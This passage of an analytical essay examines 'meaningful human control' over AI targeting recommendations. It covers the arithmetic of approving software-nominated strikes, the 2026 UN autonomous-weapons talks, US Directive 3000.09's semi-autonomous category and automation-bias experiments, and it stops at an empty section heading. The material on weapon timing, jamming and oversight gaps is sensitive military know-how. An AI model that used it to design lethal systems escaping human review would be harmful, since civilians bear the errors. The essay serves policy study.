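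The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes a similar view. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026. The ICRC (2026) headed her speech with a warning that nothing used to wage war, whether a weapon, a technology or a method, should take the fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

Both organisations want to preserve what they call "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" excludes a person who presses a button without knowing what she is approving, but it doesn't specify how much she would have to know. An argument from economics and some arithmetic can make that more exact.

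### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority over what happens. In their model, a boss has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate may propose one. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose without information. Each can put effort into finding out which projects are good, and either may fail.

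If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it as long as their interests are close enough that his proposals are usually better for her than doing nothing. Suppose she finds out 25% of the time and he independently finds out 80% of the time. She then gets her choice in 25% of cases, he gets his in 60% (80% of the remaining 75%), and in the last 15% neither knows enough to act. Although she has formal authority in every case, he has real authority more than twice as often as she does.

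Aghion and Tirole found that real authority moves further towards the subordinate when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent. A colonel who has an hour to deal with forty targets faces both conditions.

The model does not carry over completely, because software has no interests of its own. When the colonel approves whatever the software recommends, real authority passes to the people who shaped the recommendations by choosing the training data, setting the threshold or deciding which sensors to connect. They may not realise that they have this authority, since an engineer who labelled long tubes as rocket launchers in thousands of pictures was not thinking about any particular farmyard.

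Aghion and Tirole also argued that a boss may do better by not interfering, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. That may well be true of the colonel's analysts. But a program runs the same search however often the colonel overrules it, so she has less to lose by overruling software than by overruling people.

### A hundred recommendations

Suppose the software sends the colonel 100 recommendations. She knows from earlier tests that about 10 will be wrong, but not which ones. Let striking a wrong target be L times as bad as missing a right one. If L is 5, killing the farmers is as bad as letting five rocket teams escape.

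If she has no information except the list, all 100 recommendations look alike to her. If she accepts them all, she strikes 10 wrong targets, a loss of 10L, and if she refuses them all, she misses 90 right ones, a loss of 90. She should therefore accept them all if L is below 9 and refuse them all if it is above 9.

Refusing a few recommendations at random doesn't help. If she refuses one in five, she stops 2 wrong attacks and 18 right ones, or nine right attacks for each wrong one. This is worthwhile only if L is above 9, and in that case she should refuse them all.

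The colonel can therefore sensibly make only one choice, which covers the whole batch. That choice depends on the error rate and L, not on anything in the farmyard. Whoever makes it has decided what happens to the lorry. That may be the colonel, if she studied the test results and concluded that the software was good enough. If her superiors told her to clear the list by noon, they made the choice for her.

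Giving the colonel a confidence score makes little difference. If 0.87 is an accurate score, 13 of every 100 vehicles with that score are harmless, and she should approve the strike whenever L is below about 6.7. A programmer could write that rule in one line of code, and the colonel would add nothing by applying it herself.

With a weak check, such as a blurred second image of each vehicle, she flags 20% of the wrong targets and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. With a strong check, she flags 80% of the wrong targets and still 5% of the right ones. She refuses every target she flags. The last four columns show the total loss for different values of L, counting each missed right target as 1.

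| What the colonel does | Wrong targets struck | Right targets missed | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 9 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all | 10 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| Refuses all | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Uses the weak check | 8 | 4.5 | 20.5 | 44.5 | 76.5 | 164.5 |
| Uses the strong check | 2 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 44.5 |

The weak check stops 2 errors and loses 4.5 good targets, so it beats accepting everything only if L is above 2.25. Above about 10.7, the 8 errors that still get through do enough harm that she should refuse everything. The blurred image changes what she ought to do only between those values. The strong check stops 8 errors and is worth using for any L between about 0.6 and 43.

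The example also shows why the number of refusals is a poor sign of control. The colonel with the strong check refuses 12 or 13 of the 100 recommendations. A colonel who refuses one in five at random refuses 20, but she is no more likely to refuse a wrong target than a right one. Experiments have measured how often people override a machine, but it matters more whether they override it when it is wrong. One simple measure is the share of wrong targets a colonel refuses minus the share of right targets she refuses. The difference is 75 percentage points with the strong check, 15 with the weak one and zero for random refusals.

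If this is the right measure, there is no sharp line at which an approver begins to decide. The claim that she "does not decide" is strictly true only when the difference is zero, or when L is so high or so low that her check should not affect the outcome. A colonel with the blurred image has a small part in the decision about each lorry, which is a weaker claim than the critics make but easier to defend.

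Human Rights Watch would probably dislike the arithmetic, since it warns against substituting probabilities for legal judgement. L has no set value in law, and nobody should read the table as a rule for approving strikes. But the table does help show what a force would lose under the moratorium the organisation wants. The force would give up everything on the list, as in the second row, although its analysts would still find some of the 90 rocket carriers themselves and make some mistakes.

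### Evidence, time, understanding and alternatives

A colonel who cannot check a recommendation may lack any of several things. The remedies differ, and supplying one may be useless without another.

She may lack evidence, meaning information about the lorry that does not come from the software. If all she has is the score, she will know no more about the lorry after an hour than after a second. Seeing last night's footage would help, as would knowing about the broken tailgate that an analyst noticed in it.

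An approver may have the footage but lack the time to watch it. If she has to review forty targets in an hour, she has ninety seconds for each. According to Human Rights Watch, intelligence officers using Lavender reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, and in many cases only confirmed that the target was male. That check could catch a woman the system had listed by mistake, but it could not catch a man listed by mistake.

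In an *International Review of the Red Cross* article cited in the briefing, Elisenda Calvet-Martínez and Andrea Farrés-Jiménez observe that the speed and volume of such output can overwhelm the operator and encourage expediency. The briefing adds the legal argument that a force that has chosen a method leaving no time for precautions should not be able to plead that it had no time. This argument is persuasive if the force could have worked through the list more slowly, but less so if rockets are already landing on the town, because the enemy's attack then limits the time available.

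Even with the footage and enough time, the colonel may not understand the system. Suppose it tends to mistake wet irrigation pipes for launch tubes. Unless she knew this, she would check the number plate after rain instead of looking closely at the tubes. She might also take an analyst's agreement as a second opinion without knowing that he and the software had used the same video. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control. Limiting the requirement to functional understanding is sensible, because the colonel needs to know when the software tends to fail but doesn't need to follow the mathematics.

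Her choice also depends on her alternatives. If refusing means that a rocket team may fire on the town tonight, she will approve strikes she has real doubts about. Suppose instead that she can send a second drone to establish what each vehicle is, but one vehicle in ten will drive off before the drone arrives. She then loses 9 of the 90 right targets and strikes no wrong ones. If L is 5, her loss is 9, compared with 44.5 for the weak check and 50 for accepting everything. Her best choice is now to wait rather than approve, even though she has no more evidence when she chooses.

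The low pass that the crews offered at Kunduz was an alternative of this kind. It would have made their lack of evidence about the crowd matter less, but they needed the controller's agreement to fly it.

### Unverified intelligence before AI

Defenders of AI recommendations can point out that commanders have always attacked on the strength of reports they could not verify. A general who sent bombers to a factory in 1944 relied on agents he had never met and on specialists who read aerial photographs better than he could. If a human analyst proposes 100 targets and 10 are wrong, a colonel with no other information can only accept all or refuse all, just as she would if an AI had proposed them. On this argument, if she does not decide, then few commanders ever have, and the critics are using the word "decide" differently from everyone else.

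Software may even be a better source than an informant. Testers can run it on a thousand vehicles and count its errors, which nobody can do with an informant. An informant may also lie to settle a feud with a lorry's owner, a risk that doesn't arise with software.

Critics have to say what is different about AI, and some of the differences they can point to are stronger than others. One is that the colonel can ask an analyst for his reasons, such as the tailgate. Some software can also give reasons in plain English, but a program can generate a plausible reason that had no part in producing the recommendation. People do this too, so the difference is probably smaller than it seems.

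Shared errors are more serious. Twenty analysts who misread the tubes are likely to misread them in different ways, and one may correct another. If every brigade uses the same program, it may make the same mistake in every farmyard at once, and a second brigade's agreement would then be no evidence that the first was right.

The number of proposals may matter most. A human analyst needs time to prepare each one, so the number of analysts used to limit how many reached the colonel. Software removes that limit, but the number of colonels reviewing proposals stays the same. The general in 1944 could not verify his reports, but he could spend an afternoon discussing one factory with his staff.

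These problems are not unique to AI. A rushed headquarters can produce forty badly sourced targets by hand, and every brigade in an army can believe the same lying informant. So the defenders are right that an AI recommendation, like an agent's report, can be a proper basis for a decision. But this does not show that the colonel in front of the map decided. To be consistent, we should also say that some earlier commanders did not decide about their targets, because they approved reports they had no means of questioning.

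This view does not apply to Colonel Klein, who could not verify what the informant at Kunduz said but had live video and kept sending questions back. His checks were poor, but they gave him several chances to reach a different answer. The colonel with the map had no such chance, though she might still get much of the blame for a mistaken strike because she was the person nearest to it.

### Meaningful human control at the United Nations

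Governments have argued for more than ten years about human control of autonomous weapons, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Much of the argument has been about what "control" should require. The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

*Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group GGE on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its strongest provisions were about understanding. States were to test their weapons realistically, train operators, give them interfaces they could understand, and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The draft also suggested limiting how many attacks a weapon may make on its own and making sure people could deactivate it in time.

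The text would not have required anyone to have independent evidence about a particular target, which is natural given that it was about weapons that choose targets themselves. A state could therefore have followed all of it and still given its operators no way to spot the farmers' lorry.

By August 2026 the group had a draft report, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft's elements for capturing much of the substance of the talks. The group adopted a final version on 4 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. According to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), the Post's anonymous sources said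 that diplomats from the two countries rewrote the text in the last 15 hours and deleted phrases requiring the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records part of this. An Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. The group's chair replied that the report still required control and human judgement. Russia's delegate agreed that human control was important but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state, which could then count the colonel's press of a button as control.

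The lost requirement for human review might have achieved less than its supporters hoped, because a reviewer with only the weak check would stop 2 errors in 10. Still, it would have given operators a reason to demand the evidence they needed to review targets.

The September report also contains a definition that may cover more than its drafters intended. It applies to a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari argues that the looser wording could include parts of a network that only feed information to a weapon.

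In the farmyard example, the software that found the lorry would fall outside the definition because a pilot aims and fires the missile. If the brigade connected the same software to a drone that attacks on its own, it might fall inside. That is an odd result if the colonel cannot check the recommendation, because the error rate would be the same in both cases and her approval would give the farmers no extra protection.

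Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report, despite its weaknesses, as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

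Løvold (2026), writing for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, describes the last night of the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

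The states then agreed that the expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also welcomed it but conceded that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London quoted by Løvold, called the agreement a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life".

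Jurist reports that the states will not decide whether the result will be binding until the group has finished drafting it. The consensus rule will also apply then, so either Russia or the United States could still block a binding protocol.

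## How the doctrines apply to semi-autonomous weapons

Under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only targets "selected by an operator". A weapon that meets this definition avoids the senior review that most autonomous weapons must go through. If clicking "approve" on a target nominated by a machine counts as selecting it, a weapon can meet the definition even when its operator knows nothing about the target.

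### What "selected by an operator" means

The glossary to the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". Under this definition, the lorry in the farmyard might have been selected at 09:02, when the software identified it as a probable rocket carrier, or at 09:34, when the colonel approved an attack on it.

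The wording supports treating the colonel's approval as the decision to select the target. The department allows a semi-autonomous weapon to point out "potential targets" to its operator as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. A vehicle marked by the machine is therefore only a potential target until a person chooses it. The definition does not require that person to have found the target or studied it for any length of time.

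Critics can point to the word "control". If a colonel would have approved the same map and score whether the lorry held rockets or pipes, the colonel controls whether there is an attack, but not whether it hits rocket teams or farmers. The department also says that operators need good displays to make "informed and appropriate decisions", and it wants data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. A bare score does not fit well with either aim. But the specific rules for displays require only that trained operators find the display easy to understand, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. A display could meet those rules without giving the operator any facts about the lorry.

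Approving a nomination therefore probably counts as selecting under the present text. The definition requires a person's consent but sets no standard for the information or care behind it. If the brigade connects its software to an armed drone and the colonel clicks once to approve each of forty vehicles, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the brigade removes the clicks, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon and needs the review. Yet if the colonel had only the map and the score and approved everything, the drone would attack the same forty vehicles with or without the clicks.

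It is also unclear who the operator is. The glossary's definition, "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", fits the pilot but not the colonel. On a strict reading, no operator had selected the lorry until the pilot aimed at it, however many officers had approved the attack. The directive partly supports this reading by mentioning commanders and operators separately, and people who think the shooter decides would welcome it. The strict reading makes little difference when the pilot can see the lorry, but it would mean that a missile crew "selects" a building by typing in coordinates that someone else supplied.

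The 2012 edition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, said "human operator" where the current edition says "operator". The glossary now defines an operator as a person, so the change doesn't allow a machine to select targets.

### Targeting software for an aircraft or a missile unit

The software-assisted farmyard strike is the simplest of four designs used to test the five views. An analyst screens the software's proposals, the colonel approves an attack, and a crew carries it out. If the crew is flying a drone with a laser-guided missile, it can watch the yard until it releases the missile and can divert the missile for most of its flight.

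If the colonel sends the same target to a unit that fires missiles at coordinates 300 kilometres away, the last chance to refuse usually comes at launch, though some missiles can receive new instructions in flight. The launch crew won't see a boy on a bicycle or a new wall. The school in Minab stood inside a naval compound until a wall, built between 2013 and 2016, separated them (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

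The software, the analyst and the colonel's approval are the same in both cases. But people who want one person to approve a strike and another to be able to refuse it get a second judgement only from the drone crew. The launch crew has the right to refuse but almost nothing to base a refusal on, so in practice the colonel decides alone.

### A drone that finishes its attack after losing its link

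An operator flies a small armed drone by video, finds a lorry and marks it on his screen. The drone can then follow the lorry using its own camera and software. The main reason for this design is radio jamming, because the drone can keep following the lorry even if the enemy cuts the radio link.

Just Security gives two examples. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself when it attacks, could pursue a selected target after losing the link, though operators mostly flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their course without a signal and use onboard vision to identify and rank targets.

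The operator can call off the attack only while the link lasts, and the enemy may cut it. Suppose a jammer does so when the drone is two kilometres from the lorry and flying at 30 metres a second. The drone will arrive in just over a minute. If the boy turns into the yard twenty seconds after the link is cut, the operator won't know he is there and can't call off the attack.

Somebody has to decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link carries on or breaks off. Breaking off would save the boy, but it would also let the enemy defeat every such drone with a jammer. The directive does not settle this, because it requires a weapon to break off or consult its operator only if it cannot finish within the limits its users intended, and a drone that has lost its link may still be within those limits. A commander could compromise by letting drones carry on only if the link fails in the last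 ten seconds, when the drone is within 300 metres and there is less time for anyone to arrive.

The view that officials make the decision when they approve the system is stronger here than in the original farmyard case. Whoever set the drone to carry on came closer than anyone else to deciding what would happen to the boy. But the operator looked at the lorry and then chose it, so he still decided on the target.

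The software follows something that looks like the lorry the operator marked. If that lorry passes behind the barn and a different white lorry comes out, the drone may attack the wrong one. The department calls this an "unintended engagement" and wants designers to make it less likely. The drone would still count as semi-autonomous, because the classification depends on which targets its users intend it to engage.

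### A rifle sight that times the shot

With this design, a soldier marks a target through the sight and holds down the trigger. The sight measures the range and the target's movement, and the rifle fires only when the sight's computer predicts a hit. The department lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate.

All five views can accept that the soldier decides. He finds and chooses the target himself, so nobody has to trust a machine to identify it, and he can release the trigger at any point before the rifle fires. People who think the commander decides would add that the soldier is using authority the commander delegated to him in the rules of engagement.

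The sight predicts only where the bullet will go. Ramos describes a figure in an upstairs window who "could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire a weapon". The sight would predict a hit equally well in either case. If a manufacturer added software that outlined likely fighters, the sight would also propose targets. Soldiers might start to rely on the outline, though they would at least see the person for themselves.

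A delay between pressing the trigger and firing could also matter. The trial judge convicted Private Clegg of murder because he found that the car had already passed when Clegg fired his fourth shot. A soldier might press the trigger as a car comes at him, and his sight might hold the shot for a second and a half until it predicts a hit, by which time the car has gone by. He would have chosen to shoot while he was in danger, but the rifle would fire after the danger had passed. He could let go of the trigger, but he would have very little time to notice the change. A sight that cancelled any shot it could not release within half a second would avoid most of this problem, but it would also cancel some shots that would have hit.

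### Air defence with a veto

An air defence system tracks objects by radar and classifies them as friendly, hostile or unknown. In one mode, it recommends an engagement, and an officer in the battery must approve before it launches an interceptor. In the other, it engages the target unless someone stops it. Some systems, including the American Patriot, can work in either mode.

The directive classifies the mode that needs an operator's approval as semi-autonomous, and the mode in which the operator has only a veto as autonomous but operator-supervised. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones are exempt from senior review, but only for use against "materiel targets", meaning equipment. A crewed aircraft seems to count as equipment, so the exemption may cover targets with people inside.

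The two modes may leave an officer with equally little time to decide. A missile flying at 700 metres a second arrives just under 29 seconds after the radar detects it at twenty kilometres. If the system takes eight seconds to classify it, and the interceptor must launch at least twelve seconds before impact, she has between eight and nine seconds. That may be enough time to notice that the object is on an airliner's route, but not to call anyone to check.

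The two modes differ in what happens if the officer hesitates. If the system needs her approval to fire, a real missile may hit the base while she hesitates, whereas if she has only a veto, the battery will shoot down an airliner if she hesitates over it. By choosing the mode, the commander therefore chooses who bears the risk of a slow answer. The commander can reduce that risk by limiting the automatic mode to very fast objects. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second, so a minimum of 500 would exclude it and most friendly aircraft in ordinary flight, but it would also leave slower attacking missiles to the officer.

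The view that the shooter decides is hard to apply to the automatic mode because it is unclear who the shooter is. The closest candidate is the officer who switched the mode on, but she may have done so hours before the aircraft took off, when she had no grounds for any belief about it. Supporters of the view could conclude that a force should use this mode only when nearly everything that meets its criteria is a weapon in flight. That would rule it out near a busy airport unless the criteria reliably excluded airliners.

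### Who holds each right, and where the views disagree

The table's drone entries apply when the operator finds the target himself. "Last chance to refuse" means the last moment when a person can still prevent or divert the attack.

| Design | Propose | Approve | Carry out | Monitor | Last chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software with a drone crew | Software, screened by an analyst | Colonel | Pilot and sensor operator | Colonel, controller and crew | Shortly before impact, if the crew guides the missile |
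| Targeting software with a missile unit | Software, screened by an analyst | Colonel | Launch crew | Colonel and launch crew | Usually launch |
| Drone that can lose its link | Operator | Commander, or the operator under delegated authority | Operator, then the drone alone | Operator, while the link lasts | Loss of the link, if the drone is set to carry on |
| Rifle sight | Soldier | Soldier, under the rules of engagement | Soldier, with the sight timing the shot | Soldier | The moment before the rifle fires |
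| Air defence that needs approval | System | Officer in the battery | System | Battery crew | Launch, or slightly later if the crew can destroy the interceptor |
| Air defence with a veto | System | Commander, in advance, by choosing the mode | System | Battery crew | Launch, or slightly later if the crew can destroy the interceptor |

The five views name the following people as the ones who decide:

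| View | Software with a missile unit | Drone that can lose its link | Rifle sight | Air defence with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commander decides | Colonel | Commander who permitted the attack | Soldier, using delegated authority | Commander who chose the mode |
| The person who fires decides | Launch crew, with hardly any grounds | Operator, when he commits the drone to the lorry | Soldier | Nobody, or the officer who switched it on |
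| One approves and another may refuse | Colonel alone, in practice | Commander and operator, until the link fails | Soldier, unless someone else must also consent | Commander and crew, if the crew has time to judge |
| The system's approval decides | Officials who set the threshold, in part | Whoever set it to carry on, in part | Soldier, since the sight only times the shot | Commander and the people who set the criteria |
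| An approver must be able to check | Colonel, only if she has evidence besides the score | Operator for the lorry, nobody for the boy | Soldier | Commander, for all the objects together |

The views agree about the rifle sight because the last person who can refuse to fire also knows the most about the target. They disagree when one person knows the most and another has the last chance to refuse, or when that chance passes before the relevant facts are known. US policy does not classify weapons by these factors, so it puts the rifle sight in the same category as the drone for which the colonel clicks through forty vehicles.

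### When an approved formation scatters

A semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group", in which case nobody has to pick out each target. This can go wrong, as in Just Security's example of a tank formation. Reconnaissance aircraft had spotted the tanks twenty minutes before the commander launched her drones, and the tanks had dispersed by the time the drones arrived.

A tank that averages 30 kilometres an hour could have moved ten kilometres before the drones took off. To be sure of covering the whole formation, the drones would have to search a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. If they find six tanks under trees, they may be able to recognise the model, but the department expressly says that a model of tank is not a specific target group. The drones would need other evidence that those six tanks belonged to the formation, such as tracking from a surveillance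 aircraft that had followed them all the way.

Mixing up two enemy tanks is less serious than mixing up a rocket team and two farmers, since an enemy tank from another formation is usually a lawful target too. It still matters because the commander judged the danger to civilians for the place where the tanks were. If one of them has since driven into a village, she has approved an attack on it without considering the people who live next to its hiding place.

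According to Just Security, a search for the individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement, even if the drones stayed in the area the commander had assigned. That seems right unless she had considered the possibility of such a search. She could have approved attacks on any tank that surveillance had tracked continuously, within a set area and time and away from buildings. The drones would then be following her choice. Otherwise, the drones should send back pictures and let her or an operator select again, which they cannot do if jamming has cut the link.

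These answers also depend on which view one holds. Someone who thinks the commander decides will ask what her order covered, while someone who thinks an approver must be able to check will ask what the commander knew about the village. A loosely worded order could cover a tank there even if she knew nothing about the place.

### Weapons that are semi-autonomous only by policy

Anduril's Altius drones can fly a whole mission by themselves, but their operators reportedly must approve each attack. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack enemy radars without such approval since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

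The department exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function" autonomously. A drone with an autonomous mode that its users intend to use therefore needs review (unless another exemption applies), even if crews fly it by hand on most days. But a drone whose software could operate autonomously seems to be exempt if officials never intend to use that ability. Officials must document that the drone is exempt before formal development and again before fielding, and commanders need approval to use or modify it in ways the exemption doesn't cover. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review.

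These are reasonable safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell how well they work. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

People who think the commander decides see nothing strange in a weapon restrained only by orders, since armies already rely on discipline to control rifles, which can kill anyone in range. The comparison is imperfect because a rifle needs a soldier for each shot. If only a rule stops drones from choosing their own targets, one change to the rule or the settings could affect every drone in the force. Jamming makes that change more tempting. A drone that must wait for an operator's approval is useless without a link, so a commander who is losing a battle may want to drop the requirement.

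A foreign buyer may not follow the maker's policy. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes with its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya, without a data connection to the operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. Since even a UN investigation did not settle the question, other governments have to take much of a promise to keep a person in control on trust.

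### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so the farmyard software does not have to go through its testing or senior review. The department also excluded cyber systems, and Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop that other policies covered them. The department has general guidelines for AI, but NPR reported that, according to officials, its AI weapons and projects do not always follow them closely.

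One argument for treating software that only recommends targets less strictly than autonomous weapons is that its mistakes cause harm only if a person acts on them, whereas an autonomous weapon's mistake can lead directly to an attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) make this distinction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They also note that people may come to rely on the software so much that they approve its output passively.

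How much protection the person provides depends on whether she can catch the software's mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, a colonel who accepted the list with no other evidence struck all 10 wrong targets, as an autonomous weapon using the list would have. In her case, there was no difference between a direct and an indirect risk. With the strong check, she would have struck only 2, and lighter rules for the software would be easier to defend.

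Software may also take over more of the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Just Security cites Scale AI, a company that uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Such a program might find the lorry, choose a missile, calculate the blast and draft the order, leaving the colonel to click once. If the missile were an ordinary semi-autonomous weapon, the directive's rules for weapons would cover it but might not cover the program that had done nearly everything else. Just Security calls for the updated directive to make clear where such systems belong.

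The Senate committee's defence bill would cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of "target selection data and logic". The bill would also set up a repository for failures and near misses. Investigators could use the target selection records to find out why the lorry had scored 0.87. The records would help the colonel at 09:34 only if the force put them in a form she could read before approving the strike. In July, the Arms Control Association called the bill's path through Congress uncertain, and the House version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon.

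Blanchard and Bruun see three possible international approaches: adding targeting software to the existing work on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process for it, or making no special arrangements. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these. The existing UN talks have already spent years on how people supervise machines, but adding software would give states that already disagree about weapons another subject to dispute. A separate process would suit software that planners use days before anyone launches a weapon, but that process would have to start almost from nothing. With no special arrangements, the law of war would still require the colonel to do everything feasible to verify the target, but the people who supply her software would have no new duty to give her the means to do so.

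## Experiments on whether people reject wrong machine advice

The colonel's approval protects the farmers only if she refuses wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Researchers have tested whether people do this by giving soldiers, cadets and civilians simulated decisions about force, showing them a machine's advice, and counting how often they changed their answers.

Most of these researchers looked for automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output. Some also looked for algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. Either error can kill people, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

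People are sometimes right to change their answer to match a machine's. Suppose an analyst working alone identifies 70% of vehicles correctly, her software identifies 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 vehicles, the software will be right and she will be wrong on 27, and the reverse will happen on 7. When they disagree, the software is right about four times in five, so she should usually follow it. She should still hold fire if killing the farmers would be more than about four times as bad as missing a rocket team. An analyst with no information of her own has even more reason to defer. An experiment can therefore show bias only if the participants had evidence that should have led them to reject the advice.

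### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds per picture. In most of those ten rounds, after giving an answer, they received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right half the time.

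Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

These figures mix good changes with bad ones, so they don't measure bias directly. The participants also had little judgement of their own to give up, since they got only 53% of the practice rounds right with no time limit, and guessing would have got 50%.

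Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians.

This study is a better test of bias because it separates easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, from harder ones, where a feature they needed might be hidden. When the AI was wrong in an easier round, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

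Those rates include rounds in which a person had already made the same mistake as the machine and so had nothing to change. If people's first answers were right as often as they were during practice, the cadets gave up a right answer about one time in nine and the civilians about one time in three. This rough estimate suggests that some people abandon a correct judgement even when they can check it.

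Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than bias. This figure is doubtful. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the 516 rounds it counts for the cadets are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to count cadets as having rejected the advice even when they were right from the start and the AI agreed with them.

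### Simulated drone strikes with a robot that guessed

People changed their minds much more often in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants answered from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its answers were random.

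| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 people from a university | 423 people online |
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's manner had little effect. In the second experiment, people reversed 68% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. People who kept their answers had been more confident in them to begin with.

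These participants' memories were right about two-thirds of the time, so they had some information of their own. But they didn't know how accurate their memories were, and nobody told them which answers had been correct. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and if they believed that, it made sense to follow its advice.

Participants also had little chance of finding out that the robot was guessing. In twelve trials, someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree about four times with a robot that is right 90% of the time. The random robot disagreed with participants about six times. Holbrook and colleagues' results show that people trusted a useless adviser, but not that they ignored good reasons to distrust it. A military force could produce the same result by giving a competent analyst bad software and telling her nothing about its errors.

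### Soldiers and cadets who discounted the machine

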